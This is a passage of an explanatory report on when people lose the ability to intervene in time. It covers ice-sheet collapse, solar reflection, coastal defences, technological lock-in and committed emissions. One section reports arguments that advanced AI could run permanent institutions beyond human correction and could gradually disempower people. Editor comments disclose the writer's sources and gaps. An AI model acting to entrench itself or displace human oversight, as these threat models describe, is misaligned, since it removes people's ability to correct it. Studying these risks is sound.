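
### What happened to the ice in two models

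Bochow and colleagues simulated Greenland with two independent ice-sheet models, so a result found in both is less likely to be caused by the design of one. In each simulation, the local summer temperature rose steadily from 2000 to 2100, by up to 7 °C. It then fell to a chosen final level, and the model ran for another 100,000 years. The cooling took 100 years in one set of experiments and between 100 and 10,000 years in another.

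They converted local summer warming to global warming with a simple formula:

G = S / 1.19 + 0.5

Here S is the rise in Greenland's summer temperature since the late twentieth century, and G is global warming since pre-industrial times. The 0.5 is the warming that happened before the simulations began. One model lost the whole ice sheet when S stayed above 1.4 °C (G = 1.7 °C). The other kept part of its ice until S reached 2.2 °C (G ≈ 2.3 °C). Both global warming thresholds are above the 1.5 °C that Lenton and colleagues feared.

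When the cooling took only 100 years, the peak temperature did not affect the final state of the ice. A world that reached more than 6 °C and returned to 1.5 °C by 2200 kept its ice sheet, with a long-term sea-level rise of less than a metre, because the ice responds too slowly to react much to a single hot century. But cooling that much in a century is far beyond what people can do now. It would need nearly twice the carbon removal that Myles Allen calculated for a return from 4 °C to 1.5 °C.

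Greenland loses much more ice when cooling is slower. The table shows the peak sea-level rise from Greenland in scenarios where global warming eventually falls to 0.5 °C, well below today's level.

| Time taken to cool | Largest sea-level rise from Greenland |
|---|---|
| Under 500 years | About 0.5 metres |
| 1,000 years | Under 1.25 metres |
| 10,000 years | Up to about 7 metres |

In all of these cases, the ice sheet eventually grew back to nearly its present size. So by the usual definition it did not tip, even in simulations where it disappeared completely. A coastal city would have been under water for thousands of years before the ice returned.

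T for Greenland therefore depends heavily on the goal. If the goal is for the ice sheet to exist again in the distant future, people may have up to 10,000 years to cool the planet. To keep Greenland's contribution to sea-level rise below 2 metres whatever the peak temperature, they have about 1,000 years and must cool the planet to late-twentieth-century temperatures.

In the model with the lower threshold, ice that had vanished after more than 5,000 years did not always regrow, even at temperatures slightly below the threshold. This happened across a range of about half a degree, so people might have to cool the planet further to regrow the ice than they would have needed to keep it.

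Bochow and colleagues treat their thresholds as approximate. If the Arctic warms faster than their formula assumes, Greenland will reach the danger level at a lower global temperature. A weaker Atlantic circulation would cool Greenland but also bring less snow, and the models included neither effect. The agreement between the two models is better evidence for the general pattern, that much of the ice is lost unless cooling is fast, than for any particular number of degrees or years.

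### Whether West Antarctica is already collapsing

Satellites show the grounding line retreating in West Antarctica, but retreat alone doesn't prove that the ice has become unstable. According to Sutter and colleagues, the retreat may be sustaining itself, or it may be a response to natural swings in ocean temperature that have thinned the ice shelves.

Two studies from 2022 seem to conflict. Urruty and colleagues found no indication of marine ice sheet instability in the present shape of the ice. Reese and colleagues found that the present climate might nevertheless have committed part of the region to collapse. Both findings can be right if the retreat does not yet sustain itself but will once the ocean has stayed this warm for long enough. In that case, the ice has not crossed its threshold and cooler water could still prevent the collapse, but nobody has a quick way to cool the water.

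Sutter and colleagues' simulations also leave open whether people can still save Thwaites Glacier, which drains into the Amundsen Sea. The 17 versions of their model that best matched measurements of the ice from 1992 to 2017 gave different results. In a few, Thwaites was already close to its tipping point or past it, and a little more ocean warming was enough to set off the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. In most of the others, the ice survived if emissions fell quickly.

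Researchers also disagree about the pace. In a press release that appears in *Grim Outlook For Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier* (Cowing, 2024), the British Antarctic Survey warns that Thwaites and much of the West Antarctic ice sheet could be gone by the twenty-third century. In Sutter and colleagues' simulations with very high emissions, the collapse is well under way by 2300, but West Antarctica has added only 0.3 to 0.8 metres to sea level by then, compared with more than 2 metres by the year 3000. They ran most of these simulations on a coarse grid of 16-kilometre cells. On finer grids, Thwaites began to collapse much earlier, although the total ice loss by 3000 was about the same. The coarse simulations are therefore a better guide to how much ice is lost than to when the collapse begins.

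Lenton and colleagues note that the West Antarctic ice sheet has collapsed repeatedly in past warm periods between ice ages. This history makes a future collapse more plausible, but it cannot show whether one has begun.

### Losing control of the speed

A 2023 study led by Kaitlin Naughten of the British Antarctic Survey cast doubt, at least for West Antarctica, on Lenton and colleagues' claim that people could still control the speed of melting. The Independent reported its finding that melting will accelerate this century even if countries cut emissions drastically. Naughten said that "we may have lost control of the West Antarctic Ice Shelf melting" over the twenty-first century, but that action now would probably make a difference in the twenty-second century and beyond.

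Her statement is narrower than the headlines it produced. It concerns the floating shelves, whose melting speeds up the glaciers behind them, and it covers only this century. Polar Journal points out that the study did not address whether the ice sheet had already passed its tipping point. Her statement also concerns only people's lost ability to control the melting through emissions. Ted Scambos, a glaciologist not involved in the study, said that any chance of halting the melting would require removing some of the carbon dioxide already in the air, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

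The delay comes from the ocean. When Sutter and colleagues simulated people starting to reflect sunlight away from Earth in 2020, the air over Antarctica stopped warming within a few years. The water below the surface kept warming, by roughly 0.5 °C until about 2050 and then slowly until 2300. The team expects the effect of different emissions pathways on Antarctica's ice to be hard to detect before the second half of this century, and the effect on sea level to appear later still. In some models that include collapsing ice cliffs, the effects of the pathways diverge sooner.

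If cuts made in 2026 begin to slow the melting only after 2100, the reaction time is at least 74 years. Anyone who wants to slow it before then has at most 74 years, so the ratio is at least 1 and control is lost. For melting in the twenty-third century, T is nearly 200 years or more, and the same cuts can still work in time. Lenton and colleagues' claim therefore still holds over centuries, but people who start cutting emissions now will probably not live to see the benefit in West Antarctica.

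Naughten also said that preserving the ice sheet in its historical state would have required action decades ago. That puts the deadline before the *Nature* article appeared, and perhaps before anyone could have known about it.

### Reflecting sunlight as a late response

Reflecting sunlight could in principle shorten the reaction time, because it cools the air much faster than emission cuts do. The best-known method is to spread fine particles in the stratosphere, where they would send some sunlight back into space.

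Sutter and colleagues tested whether reflecting sunlight could save the West Antarctic ice sheet. They took temperatures from a global climate model that ran until 2300, extended them to the year 3000 by repeating the last 30 years, and fed them into their 17 versions of the ice model. They compared high, medium and low emissions pathways, of which the medium one is closest to current policies. For the high and medium pathways, they tried starting to reflect sunlight in 2020, 2040, 2060 or 2080.

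| Emissions | Reflection begins | Share of runs in which West Antarctica collapses | Median Antarctic sea-level rise by 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | never | 24% | 0.75 metres |
| High | 2020 | about the same | 0.5 metres |
| High | 2040 | 70% | 0.9 metres |
| High | 2060 | 76% | 1.2 metres |
| High | 2080 | 82% | 1.4 metres |
| High | never | all | roughly 3 to 4 metres (range) |
| Medium | 2040 | 35% | not stated |
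| Medium | never | about two thirds | not stated |

With high emissions, delaying the start from 2020 to 2040 removes most of the chance of saving the ice sheet. Later starts mostly fail to prevent the collapse, and the differences between them are small, since 70%, 76% and 82% correspond to 12, 13 and 14 runs out of 17. A late start still slows the collapse considerably. Sea level rises more with each delay, but even a start in 2080 limits the rise to less than half of what it would be without reflecting sunlight.

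With medium emissions, starting in 2040 roughly halves the risk, but starting in the second half of the century mostly fails. The latest useful starting date among those tested is therefore about 2040, which is 14 years from now. Before then, countries would have to agree, do the research and build the equipment. If that took 20 years, the ratio of time needed to time left would be 1.4, and they would miss the date. So far, researchers have worked only with models and in laboratories, and Sutter and colleagues note that proposed outdoor experiments have met social and political resistance.

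The simulations may overestimate or underestimate how well reflecting sunlight could protect the ice sheet. McCusker and colleagues (2015) found increased upwelling of ocean water and concluded that stratospheric particles could not preserve the ice sheet. Sutter and colleagues' climate model did not show this increase, but it warms more strongly than most models, which would make the ice harder to save. Sutter and colleagues also tested only enough reflection to stop further warming. Once a collapse has started, they write, an intervention would have to reverse the warming, and stronger cooling might delay the loss for longer.

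While greenhouse gas concentrations stay high, people would probably also have to keep replacing the particles for centuries, perhaps millennia. If they stopped suddenly, the suppressed warming would return quickly. Reflection could also shift monsoons, and it does not address the carbon dioxide that acidifies the ocean. A later conference summary by Sutter, Frölicher and colleagues, *Could planetary scale solar radiation management prevent a West Antarctic Ice Sheet collapse*, describes the remaining ways to protect the ice sheet, rapid decarbonisation or almost immediate reflection, as either politically unrealistic or imprudent. In the 2023 paper, they recommend cutting emissions to net zero without delay. In their simulations, low emissions protected the ice about as well as reflection that began in 2020, without the side effects.

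### A timing test for the coast

Even if people can no longer save an ice sheet, they can still prepare for the rise in sea level. Naughten, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, said that coastal communities "will either have to build around or be abandoned". The danger is that the sea will rise above existing defences before new ones are ready or residents have moved. A city or national government can respond to this without waiting for the rest of the world to stop emitting.

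If the sea rises at a steady rate, the time left is:

T = H / r

If the existing defences can withstand a further sea-level rise of H, and the sea rises by r each year, the time left is H / r. The ratio of reaction time, τ, to time left is then τ × r / H, so halving the rate of rise halves the ratio. Slowing the melting is therefore useful even when the final loss of ice is the same.

A realistic τ might be 50 years. For a region that people must abandon or largely rebuild, Naughten said in Polar Journal, "having 50 years lead time is going to make all the difference". Suppose a city's defences can withstand another 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, and that warming seawater and mountain glaciers raise the sea by 4 millimetres a year. If the ice sheets add 1 millimetre a year, the city has 100 years, and the ratio of τ to the time left is 0.5. If they add 10 millimetres a year, the city has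 36 years, the ratio is 1.4, and a 50-year project will finish too late.

The speed also determines what the city has to build. A barrier that takes 50 years to complete and must then last 100 has to allow for 150 years of rise, which is 75 centimetres at the slower rate and 2.1 metres at the faster one.

Assuming a steady rate is dangerous if the rise is accelerating, because it overestimates the time left. Suppose the sea is rising by 4 millimetres a year now, and this rate grows by 0.1 millimetres every year. The sea will rise by the 50 centimetres in 68 years, not the 125 years that a steady 4 millimetres a year would take. After 20 years of waiting, it will have risen by 10 centimetres and the rate will be 6 millimetres a year. A planner who divides the remaining 40 centimetres by 6 millimetres a year will find 67 years left, and a comfortable ratio of 0.75 for a 50-year project. Only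 48 years will remain, which is too short to finish the project.

Waiting to see how fast the sea rises is therefore risky, especially if the effect of emissions on Antarctica's ice stays hidden for decades. The city can start the slowest work early, such as reserving land and planning where people could move, and choose a barrier that engineers can raise later. If the sea rises slowly, the city will have spent money sooner than it needed to. But if 3 metres of rise is already unavoidable, it will need most of that work eventually. The sea would take 600 years to rise 3 metres at 5 millimetres a year and a little over 200 at 14, so slower melting keeps each barrier useful for longer and gives people more generations in which to move.

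<!-- For the editor: (1) The paper by Naughten and colleagues (2023) came marked "background only, never named", so its design and numbers are missing and the account rests on press reports. If you clear the paper, they can be added. (2) Steffen's 20 to 25 years is taken from your brief. Its source is the Guardian interview, which the researcher's tool refused. I have still seen no decision on the Air Mail reprint, so I did not use it. (3) The researcher found nothing by Haasnoot and colleagues and no 2025 or 2026 study on whether West Antarctica is collapsing. The coastal examples are my own arithmetic with assumed rates, apart from Naughten's 50 years. (4) Urruty, Reese and McCusker are reported from their titles and from Sutter and colleagues' references to them. -->

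## Technologies and institutions that become hard to change

People could in principle replace keyboards, power plants or constitutions at any time, but doing so usually becomes more expensive as more people come to depend on them. These technologies and institutions have no threshold like an ice sheet's, past which it keeps shrinking whatever people decide. Instead, the intervention time left, T, ends when the change costs more than people can or will pay, so a rich government may have more time than a poor one.

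### Why early choices matter more than late ones

Economists call a process path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including accidents. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) describes path dependence as a property of processes that are contingent and cannot run backwards. A common cause is increasing returns, where a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. For example, a track gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting railways use it (*Path Dependence*, EH.net).

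*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists could use, so both had a good reason to choose QWERTY whether or not it was the best layout.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models the idea. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half, the R type, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S type, prefer B. The payoffs below follow the layout in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, with invented numbers.

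| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R type | 10 + 2 for each user of A | 5 + 2 for each user of B |
| S type | 5 + 2 for each user of A | 10 + 2 for each user of B |

Everyone starts with a preference worth 5. Once A is three users ahead, its lead is worth 6, so everyone who arrives from then on chooses A, even the S type. The next table shows A's chance of taking over the market at each lead. It also shows the average cost of reopening the competition by paying each newcomer just enough to choose B until A is only two users ahead.

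| A's lead | Chance that A takes over | Cost of reopening the competition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
| 1 | 67% | none |
| 2 | 83% | none |
| 3 | 100% | 6 |
| 5 | 100% | 24 |
| 10 | 100% | 104 |
| 20 | 100% | 414 |

The first arrival moves A's chance from 50% to either 67% or 33%. After lock-in, one more arrival changes nothing, and the cost of turning back roughly quadruples each time the lead doubles. A fixed subsidy also soon stops working. Once A is eight users ahead, paying 10 to everyone who chooses B changes no one's choice. This fits Arthur's conclusion that standard taxes and subsidies may not easily change a locked-in market.

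Lock-in is also hard to see when it happens. In this example, lock-in takes nine arrivals on average, at which point the winner would have six users and the loser three. An observer would see that a third of users still prefer the other product. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a working-paper version of Arthur's article, points out that small events do not always average out. They would average out here if the number of users did not affect the payoffs, and each technology would end up with about half the market.

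### Whether harmful lock-in is common

Lock-in does harm only if people end up with something worse than they could have had. Liebowitz and Margolis argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995) that this is rarer than it seems. They distinguished three situations:

- An early choice had lasting effects, but the result is no worse than the alternative.
- The result is worse, but nobody could have known that when they chose.
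- The result is worse, and people could have known and chosen better at an acceptable cost.

Only the last is a mistake that someone could have corrected, and they considered the assumptions behind it "highly restrictive and implausible". If a better technology is worth more than the cost of switching, its owner can profit by organising the switch, for instance by selling cheaply to the first users or training them for free. In a later encyclopedia entry, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of inferior lock-in had no empirical support in private markets, but that less was known about other settings.

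David (1997) replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that their classification was of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy. The classification does leave out a kind of lost control that matters for the timing test. If people would have chosen differently with information that arrived ten years too late, no market has failed, but they have still lost control of the outcome. The argument about profit also works poorly for pollution, because the people who would gain from a switch are scattered across the world or not yet born, so nobody can charge them for it.

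Switching costs can nevertheless set a deadline. According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a switch pays only if the present value of the gain exceeds the switching cost. Suppose a better keyboard would save a typist £200 a year and retraining costs £1,500. At an interest rate of 5%, ten years of savings are worth about £1,540 today, and nine years about £1,420. Retraining is therefore worthwhile for a typist with ten years left to work but not for one with nine. A typist with 30 years left has 20 years in which to switch, so T is 20 years.

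### Collingridge's dilemma

People discover the harms of many technologies only after they have come to depend on them. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* describes this as a trade-off between knowing a technology's effects and being able to influence them easily.

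*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as companies deploy it on a large scale and it becomes part of social and economic life. Wide use therefore causes both halves of the dilemma. It produces evidence of harm while creating the dependence that makes change expensive.

In terms of timing, the dilemma is that detection may finish only after change has become unaffordable. Suppose that a product has 1,000 users in its first year and that the number doubles every year. It harms one user in 10,000 each year, and a regulator needs 30 cases to be sure. If replacing the product costs £100 per user and the country will pay at most £10 million, it can afford to replace it for up to 100,000 users. The product passes that number in its eighth year, but the thirtieth case appears only in its ninth, when it has 256,000 users, so T runs out before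 the regulator begins to decide what to do.

The result depends on how common the harm is and how fast the product spreads:

- If the harm is ten times as common, the regulator has its 30 cases by the end of the fifth year, when there are 16,000 users. It then has about two years to act.
- If the product gains only 1,000 users a year instead of doubling, the evidence takes 24 years to arrive. But the product then has just 24,000 users, and replacing it costs £2.4 million.

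In the slow case, the regulator waits much longer for proof but still has time to act on it. Releasing a technology slowly can therefore be safer even if nobody studies it any harder, though people who would benefit from it have to wait longer.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control and keep their options open. For instance, an electricity company could build several small power stations instead of one large one, so that it could stop after the second if demand fell. He accepted that this flexibility costs money, since small stations usually cost more per unit of power.

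4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, published a similar proposal to build infrastructure with reversible parts, so that people can remove and recycle it if it proves useless or harmful. Reversible design lowers the cost of switching, but it may add little time to intervene when a technology spreads fast. If it cut the replacement cost in the example from £100 to £20 per user, the country could afford to replace the product for 500,000 users. With the number of users doubling every year, the product would pass that limit in its tenth year instead of its eighth.

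The dilemma has exceptions, because people can sometimes learn about some of a technology's effects before they depend on it. For example, drug companies have to test medicines on volunteers before selling them, though these trials still miss rare or delayed side effects.

Entrenched technologies can also be replaced. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators for decades when scientists warned in 1974 that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the use of these chemicals, and later to end it. The change was affordable even at that late stage because substitutes were available and relatively few companies made the chemicals.

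A further objection concerns who controls a technology. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling review Collingridge's work in light of later concerns about accountability and the public's role in decisions about technology. Those concerns matter for timing because the people a technology harms often know about the harm before the regulator does. If officials ignored early complaints, they were partly to blame for not knowing, and could have reacted sooner by listening.

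### Emissions from machines that already exist

Power plants and factories are an unusual case of entrenchment, because researchers can calculate roughly how much harm is still to come. A new coal plant can run for decades, and its owner has little reason to close it before it has earned back its cost. The emissions that existing machines will produce if they run for their normal lives are called committed emissions. Tsinghua University's *Development of Global Energy Infrastructure Emissions Database (GID)* (2023) calculates them as:

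committed emissions = yearly emissions × (expected lifetime − present age)

A 12-year-old plant that emits 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and is due to run until it is 40 has committed emissions of 112 million tonnes. Closing it at 25 would reduce them to 52 million.

In *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated that the energy infrastructure in place in 2018 would emit 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over its remaining life, assuming lifetimes of 40 years for power plants and industrial boilers and 15 years for cars. This exceeded the 420 to 580 billion tonnes they gave as the remaining budget for 1.5 °C. Power plants planned or under construction would have added another 188 billion tonnes.

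More than half of the 658 billion tonnes came from electricity, and 41% came from China, where the average coal plant was only 11 years old. The average American coal plant was almost 40, so the United States had much less left to emit from its coal plants.

The total depends heavily on how long power plants and factories run and how hard their owners use them. Tong and colleagues varied both.

| Lifetime | Share of full capacity used | Committed emissions (billion tonnes) |
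|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 20% | about 200 |
| 40 years | 53% (historical average) | 658 |
| 60 years | 80% | almost 1,500 |

At the historical rate of use, retiring all the machines five years earlier would prevent 70 to 100 billion tonnes of emissions. To stay within the 1.5 °C budget without removing or capturing carbon dioxide, owners would have had to cut the machines' lifetimes to less than 25 years or run them at under 30% of capacity. "Committed" emissions here are therefore those that will happen unless somebody pays to prevent them.

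Avoiding these emissions by retiring equipment early may cost less than it seems. In Tong and colleagues' estimate, power and industry account for 519 billion tonnes of the total, but their equipment is worth only about $5 trillion, less than a quarter of the value of all the machines counted. Writing it off would cost about $10 for each tonne avoided. This excludes the cost of building replacements and the effect on workers, which could be much larger.

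Researchers get a different total if they count the emissions committed by fossil fuel extraction sites. Trout, Muttitt and colleagues, in *Existing fossil fuel extraction would warm the world beyond 1.5 °C*, estimated that existing oil and gas fields and coal mines, including those under construction, had committed 936 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The two totals overlap because power plants often burn the coal that those mines produce, so adding them would count much of the carbon twice.

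### How long plants really last

The 40-year lifetime is an average, and many plants outlive it. Tsinghua University's update, which covers more than 100,000 facilities up to 2021, found that coal units over 40 years old emitted 1.15 billion tonnes that year, up from 0.04 billion in 1990. The simple formula would assign those units no committed emissions. But 59% of the world's fuel-burning power capacity was under 20 years old.

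Politics can lengthen a coal plant's life as well as shorten it. Canary Media reports that the Trump administration has issued emergency orders to stop coal plants from closing, and that many American utilities are postponing closures because electricity demand is growing quickly, partly because of data centres. Running the example plant for ten more years would add 40 million tonnes to its emissions.

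*Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression* therefore replaces the flat 40 years with a forecast for each plant. It also scores each country's lock-in by the age of its coal plants, their total capacity and coal's share of its electricity. A government can use such a score to see years ahead that its plants will be expensive to close.

*Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants* (Rhoden, 2026) models the owners of 850 European plants, who decide every five years whether to keep running them or close them for good. Closing becomes the better choice for owners of gas plants at a carbon price of about €45 a tonne, for hard coal at €47 and for lignite, a dirtier kind of coal, at €68. At €80, roughly the European average in 2025, every plant would close at once, which would avoid 5.7 billion tonnes of emissions by 2049 compared with running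 them all.

European owners have not closed all their plants at about that price, so the model leaves out something important. It fixes the electricity price at €80 a megawatt-hour, but closing so many plants would raise it. The gas plants in the model stay open at €95 or more. The model also ignores payments to owners for keeping plants in reserve. Rhoden presents the results as an illustration of how owners decide, not as a forecast.

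The model is more useful for showing why owners wait to close plants. If the carbon price might fall again, an owner who closes a plant permanently gives up the chance to profit from it later. In the model, the carbon price at which an owner would close a hard coal plant rose from €42 when the price was stable to €47 when it was uncertain, even though the expected price was the same. The owner is following Collingridge's advice to keep options open, but every year of waiting adds carbon dioxide that other people cannot easily remove. A government could shorten the wait by making the carbon price predictable.

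The carbon price also doesn't close the dirtiest plants first. In Rhoden's model, gas plants close before lignite plants because gas is expensive to buy, although lignite emits nearly three times as much per unit of electricity. *Large emission mitigation potential from sequencing fossil fuel extraction infrastructure retirement* notes that closing the dirtiest equipment first cuts emissions fastest for the same amount of energy.

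Closing coal plants early now comes too late to keep emissions within the carbon budget for 1.5 °C. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, project that the budget for an even chance of meeting that limit will run out by 2029, about three years sooner than subtracting emissions from the 2019 budget would suggest. A Chinese coal plant of average age in 2018 would reach 40 in 2047, so even if it closed 15 years early, it would run until 2032. Closing it early would still help to keep warming below 2 °C.

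### Institutions that might never change

Institutions become entrenched for some of the same reasons as keyboard layouts. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) argues that institutions help people coordinate by giving them matching expectations, so that each person follows a rule because they expect others to follow it. David also compares an organisation's codes and channels of communication to long-lasting equipment, because people invest in learning them and would have to start again under a new system.

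Institutions have always changed in the end. Leaders die, successors interpret the rules differently, and rivals or rebellions overthrow governments that refuse to adapt. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do.

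Their argument has three main steps:

1. Computers can store a detailed description of an institution's goals and correct copying errors, so the goals need not drift.
2. AI systems that reliably pursue those goals could run the institution without ageing or being replaced by successors with other views.
3. If the institution held most of the world's economic and military power, no rival could overthrow it.

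They conclude that it would be technically possible for such an institution to last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This would require AI whose goals people can set reliably, and either broad agreement among the major powers or one group's victory over the rest. The founders could also let later generations amend the rules, in which case the institution's stability would protect that power.

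Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an event that could serve as a deadline for intervention, though they give no calendar date. T, the time left to intervene, ends when the institution gains enough power to defend itself against everyone else. Before then, opponents can refuse to hand over the power, and afterwards they would have to defeat the institution. Intervening therefore becomes much harder all at once, whereas in Arthur's model change gets harder with each new user. A government watching for a gradual increase in difficulty might see nothing unusual until it was too late to intervene.

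In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) argues that events this century could permanently change how well the long-term future is likely to go, even if they don't settle every detail of it. His examples include institutions run by AI and the settlement of space, where the first arrivals might keep what they claim. A sceptic would object that most attempts to shape the distant future have faded within a few generations. MacAskill replies that new technology could remove the turnover that made them fade.

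Like the forecast for the Atlantic circulation, "this century" covers too wide a range of dates for a timing test. The events on his list are better signals, because people can see when rules for space or for AI-run institutions are being drafted. He doesn't estimate how hard it would be to reverse a bad outcome. Liebowitz and Margolis's evidence doesn't settle that either, since it comes from private markets, where new companies can enter and customers can leave.

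### Losing influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if nobody founds a permanent institution and no AI system seizes power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, companies and governments can give less weight to what people want.

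The losses in one area can then spread to another. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. As AI replaces workers, that revenue shrinks and the government comes to depend on a few companies that own AI systems. Those companies gain influence over laws, including laws that would protect workers or limit AI. Each step may look reasonable to the people who take it, because a company or country that refuses to use AI could fall behind its competitors.

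One reply is that people can keep influence without working. Pensioners produce little that governments need, yet they vote, own property and often get their way. If people owned AI systems that served them faithfully, they could use those systems to defend their interests. The counterargument is that pensioners rely on courts, elections and armies that other people staff. Ownership protects people only while those institutions enforce it, and giving each person a loyal AI adviser does not stop competition among them all.

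Kulveit and colleagues name signals more clearly than the other two works do. They suggest tracking measures such as the share of the economy that comes from AI rather than human labour. They don't say what share would be too much, so the measure can show the direction of change but not how much time is left. It is also unknown how hard the change would be to reverse, though their argument implies that reversal gets harder as people lose the means to bring it about.

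The timing test is harder to pass here than a single calculation suggests, because waiting both shortens T and slows the response. People would have to respond through the same governments and markets that are slipping from their control. With an ice sheet, waiting also shortens T but need not slow the response. Suppose that 30 years remain, and that a reform would take 10 years today but one year longer for every year of delay. The ratio of response time to T is now 0.33. After 10 years of waiting, the reform would take 20 years and 20 would remain, so the ratio would be 1. If the reform always took 10 years, people could wait 20 years before the ratio reached 1.

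<!-- For the editor: (1) The researcher supplied no pages for Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, for MacAskill or for Kulveit and colleagues. Those passages, including the titles and the 2022 date, come from my general knowledge and carry no markers; please check them against the originals before publishing. The replies are arguments of my own, not published ones. (2) Collingridge's remedy, David's account of QWERTY, the three situations in Liebowitz and Margolis, and the chlorofluorocarbon example also go beyond the excerpts supplied. (3) The pages read from the Tsinghua update did not include its new total for committed emissions, so the latest total here is still Tong and colleagues' figure for 2018. (4) The adoption, typist, product and reform examples are my own arithmetic with invented numbers. -->

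## What counts as having lost control

Under the timing test, people have either kept control or lost it. But people who can no longer prevent something may still affect when it happens, how fast, on what scale and with how much harm. Each of these has its own reaction time, τ, and can have its own time left to intervene, T.

Suppose that a dam will burst in 10 days unless somebody intervenes. The table gives invented times for five things the authorities could try.

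| Goal | Action | τ | τ / T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the dam from bursting | Repair it | 30 days | 3 |
| Delay the burst | Lower the water a little | 4 days | 0.4 |
| Make the water escape more slowly | Pile rock against the outer face | 6 days | 0.6 |
| Make the flood smaller | Drain half the reservoir | 8 days | 0.8 |
| Reduce the harm | Evacuate the valley | 2 days | 0.2 |

The authorities fail the test for the repair but pass it for everything else. Delaying the burst can also restore their control over the outcome. If lowering the water delays the burst by 25 days, T becomes 35 days and the engineers can finish the repair.

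Whether control has been lost depends on the goal, as with the temperature limits. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They wrote the definition for debates about AI, but it also covers governments, companies and heating systems. It excludes goals that need no action, such as the sun rising, and goals that people reach only by luck, such as winning a lottery.

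On this definition, someone can control one goal but not another, even when one is part of the other. A delivery company can make sure parcels arrive on time without controlling how each driver handles the truck. Whether there is control also depends on who is supposed to have it, because the driver controls things the company does not.

The word "lost" implies that somebody once had control. If it became too late to save an ice sheet before anyone could have known it was in danger, people never had control of its survival. The ice melts either way, but people are not to blame if they could not have known in time.

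### What people could do and what they will do

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater may be powerful enough to warm a room in a blizzard, but the room will still get cold if the owner has set the heater never to run at full power. They judge whether someone is in control only by what the system will do.

The timing test therefore has two values of τ. Suppose a country has 25 years left to replace its power plants. It could do so in 15 years, but under its present policies it will take 40. The ratio is 0.6 for what it could do and 1.6 for what it will do. Calling this a loss of control is accurate as a forecast, but it could let the government present a choice as an inability. Giving both ratios avoids this and shows how much a change of policy could achieve.

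Humanity rarely has a single reaction time, because states and companies decide separately. Chin and colleagues give the example of a deadlocked parliament, which still exists but cannot set a goal. A group of states can deadlock in the same way, and the delay depends on how many of them must join the response.

Suppose ten states each have an 80% chance of agreeing to act within ten years, and they decide independently. If the response needs all ten, the chance that it can start by then is 11%. If any seven are enough, the chance is 88%, and if any one state can act alone, it is almost 100%. Real states do not decide independently. Each may wait for the others, which slows agreement, or one may persuade the rest by going first.

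A group can therefore shorten its reaction time by choosing a response that needs fewer members. But if one state can start the response alone, it can do so even if the other nine object.

### States between control and loss

A system may be safe only because people keep intervening, or it may already be in trouble but still recoverable. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) classifies both cases. It compares the world to a boat on a river with sunny and dark stretches, where the sunny ones represent acceptable conditions. The crew can drift, which represents doing nothing, or row, but in some places the current is too strong to row against.

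| Region | What people can do there |
|---|---|
| Shelter | Conditions are acceptable and will stay so without any intervention. |
| Glade | People can reach a shelter without passing through unacceptable conditions. |
| Lake | People can keep conditions acceptable by intervening forever, or reach a shelter by passing through unacceptable conditions. |
| Backwater | People can keep conditions acceptable by intervening forever, but cannot reach a shelter. |
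| Eddy | People can return to acceptable conditions repeatedly but cannot stay there. |
| Abyss | People cannot avoid ending up in a trench, though conditions may still be acceptable now. |
| Trench | Conditions are unacceptable and people can never return to acceptable ones. |

Shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters together correspond roughly to the viability kernel, the set of states from which people can keep conditions acceptable. The classification also includes states where conditions are already unacceptable but people can still reach a shelter or a backwater.

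The timing test could give the same reassuring result for a shelter and a backwater, although a backwater stays acceptable only as long as people keep managing it. In Heitzig and colleagues' example of a backwater, people keep conditions acceptable by controlling nature in minute detail, and they can no longer reach a shelter because the ecosystem has changed irreversibly. People in an abyss may see nothing wrong, although they have already lost control of where the system will end up.

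In one model, two kinds of plant compete for a field, and the farmers want plants to cover at least 65% of it. At the usual harvest rate, the first kind covers only 52%. Halving the harvest raises this to 79%, but the farmers must keep harvesting at the lower rate forever. According to the model's equations, cover would fall below 65% about three units of time after they returned to the usual rate. If a unit is one year, they would have about three years to halve the harvest again.

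The second kind of plant would cover 79% at the usual harvest rate, so it would need no limit. But each kind changes the soil to suit itself, and switching would mean poor harvests while neither grew well. The farmers have to choose between avoiding the poor harvests and eventually being safe without a limit. If they would accept 45% cover, the first kind would need no limit either, and the same field would count as a shelter.

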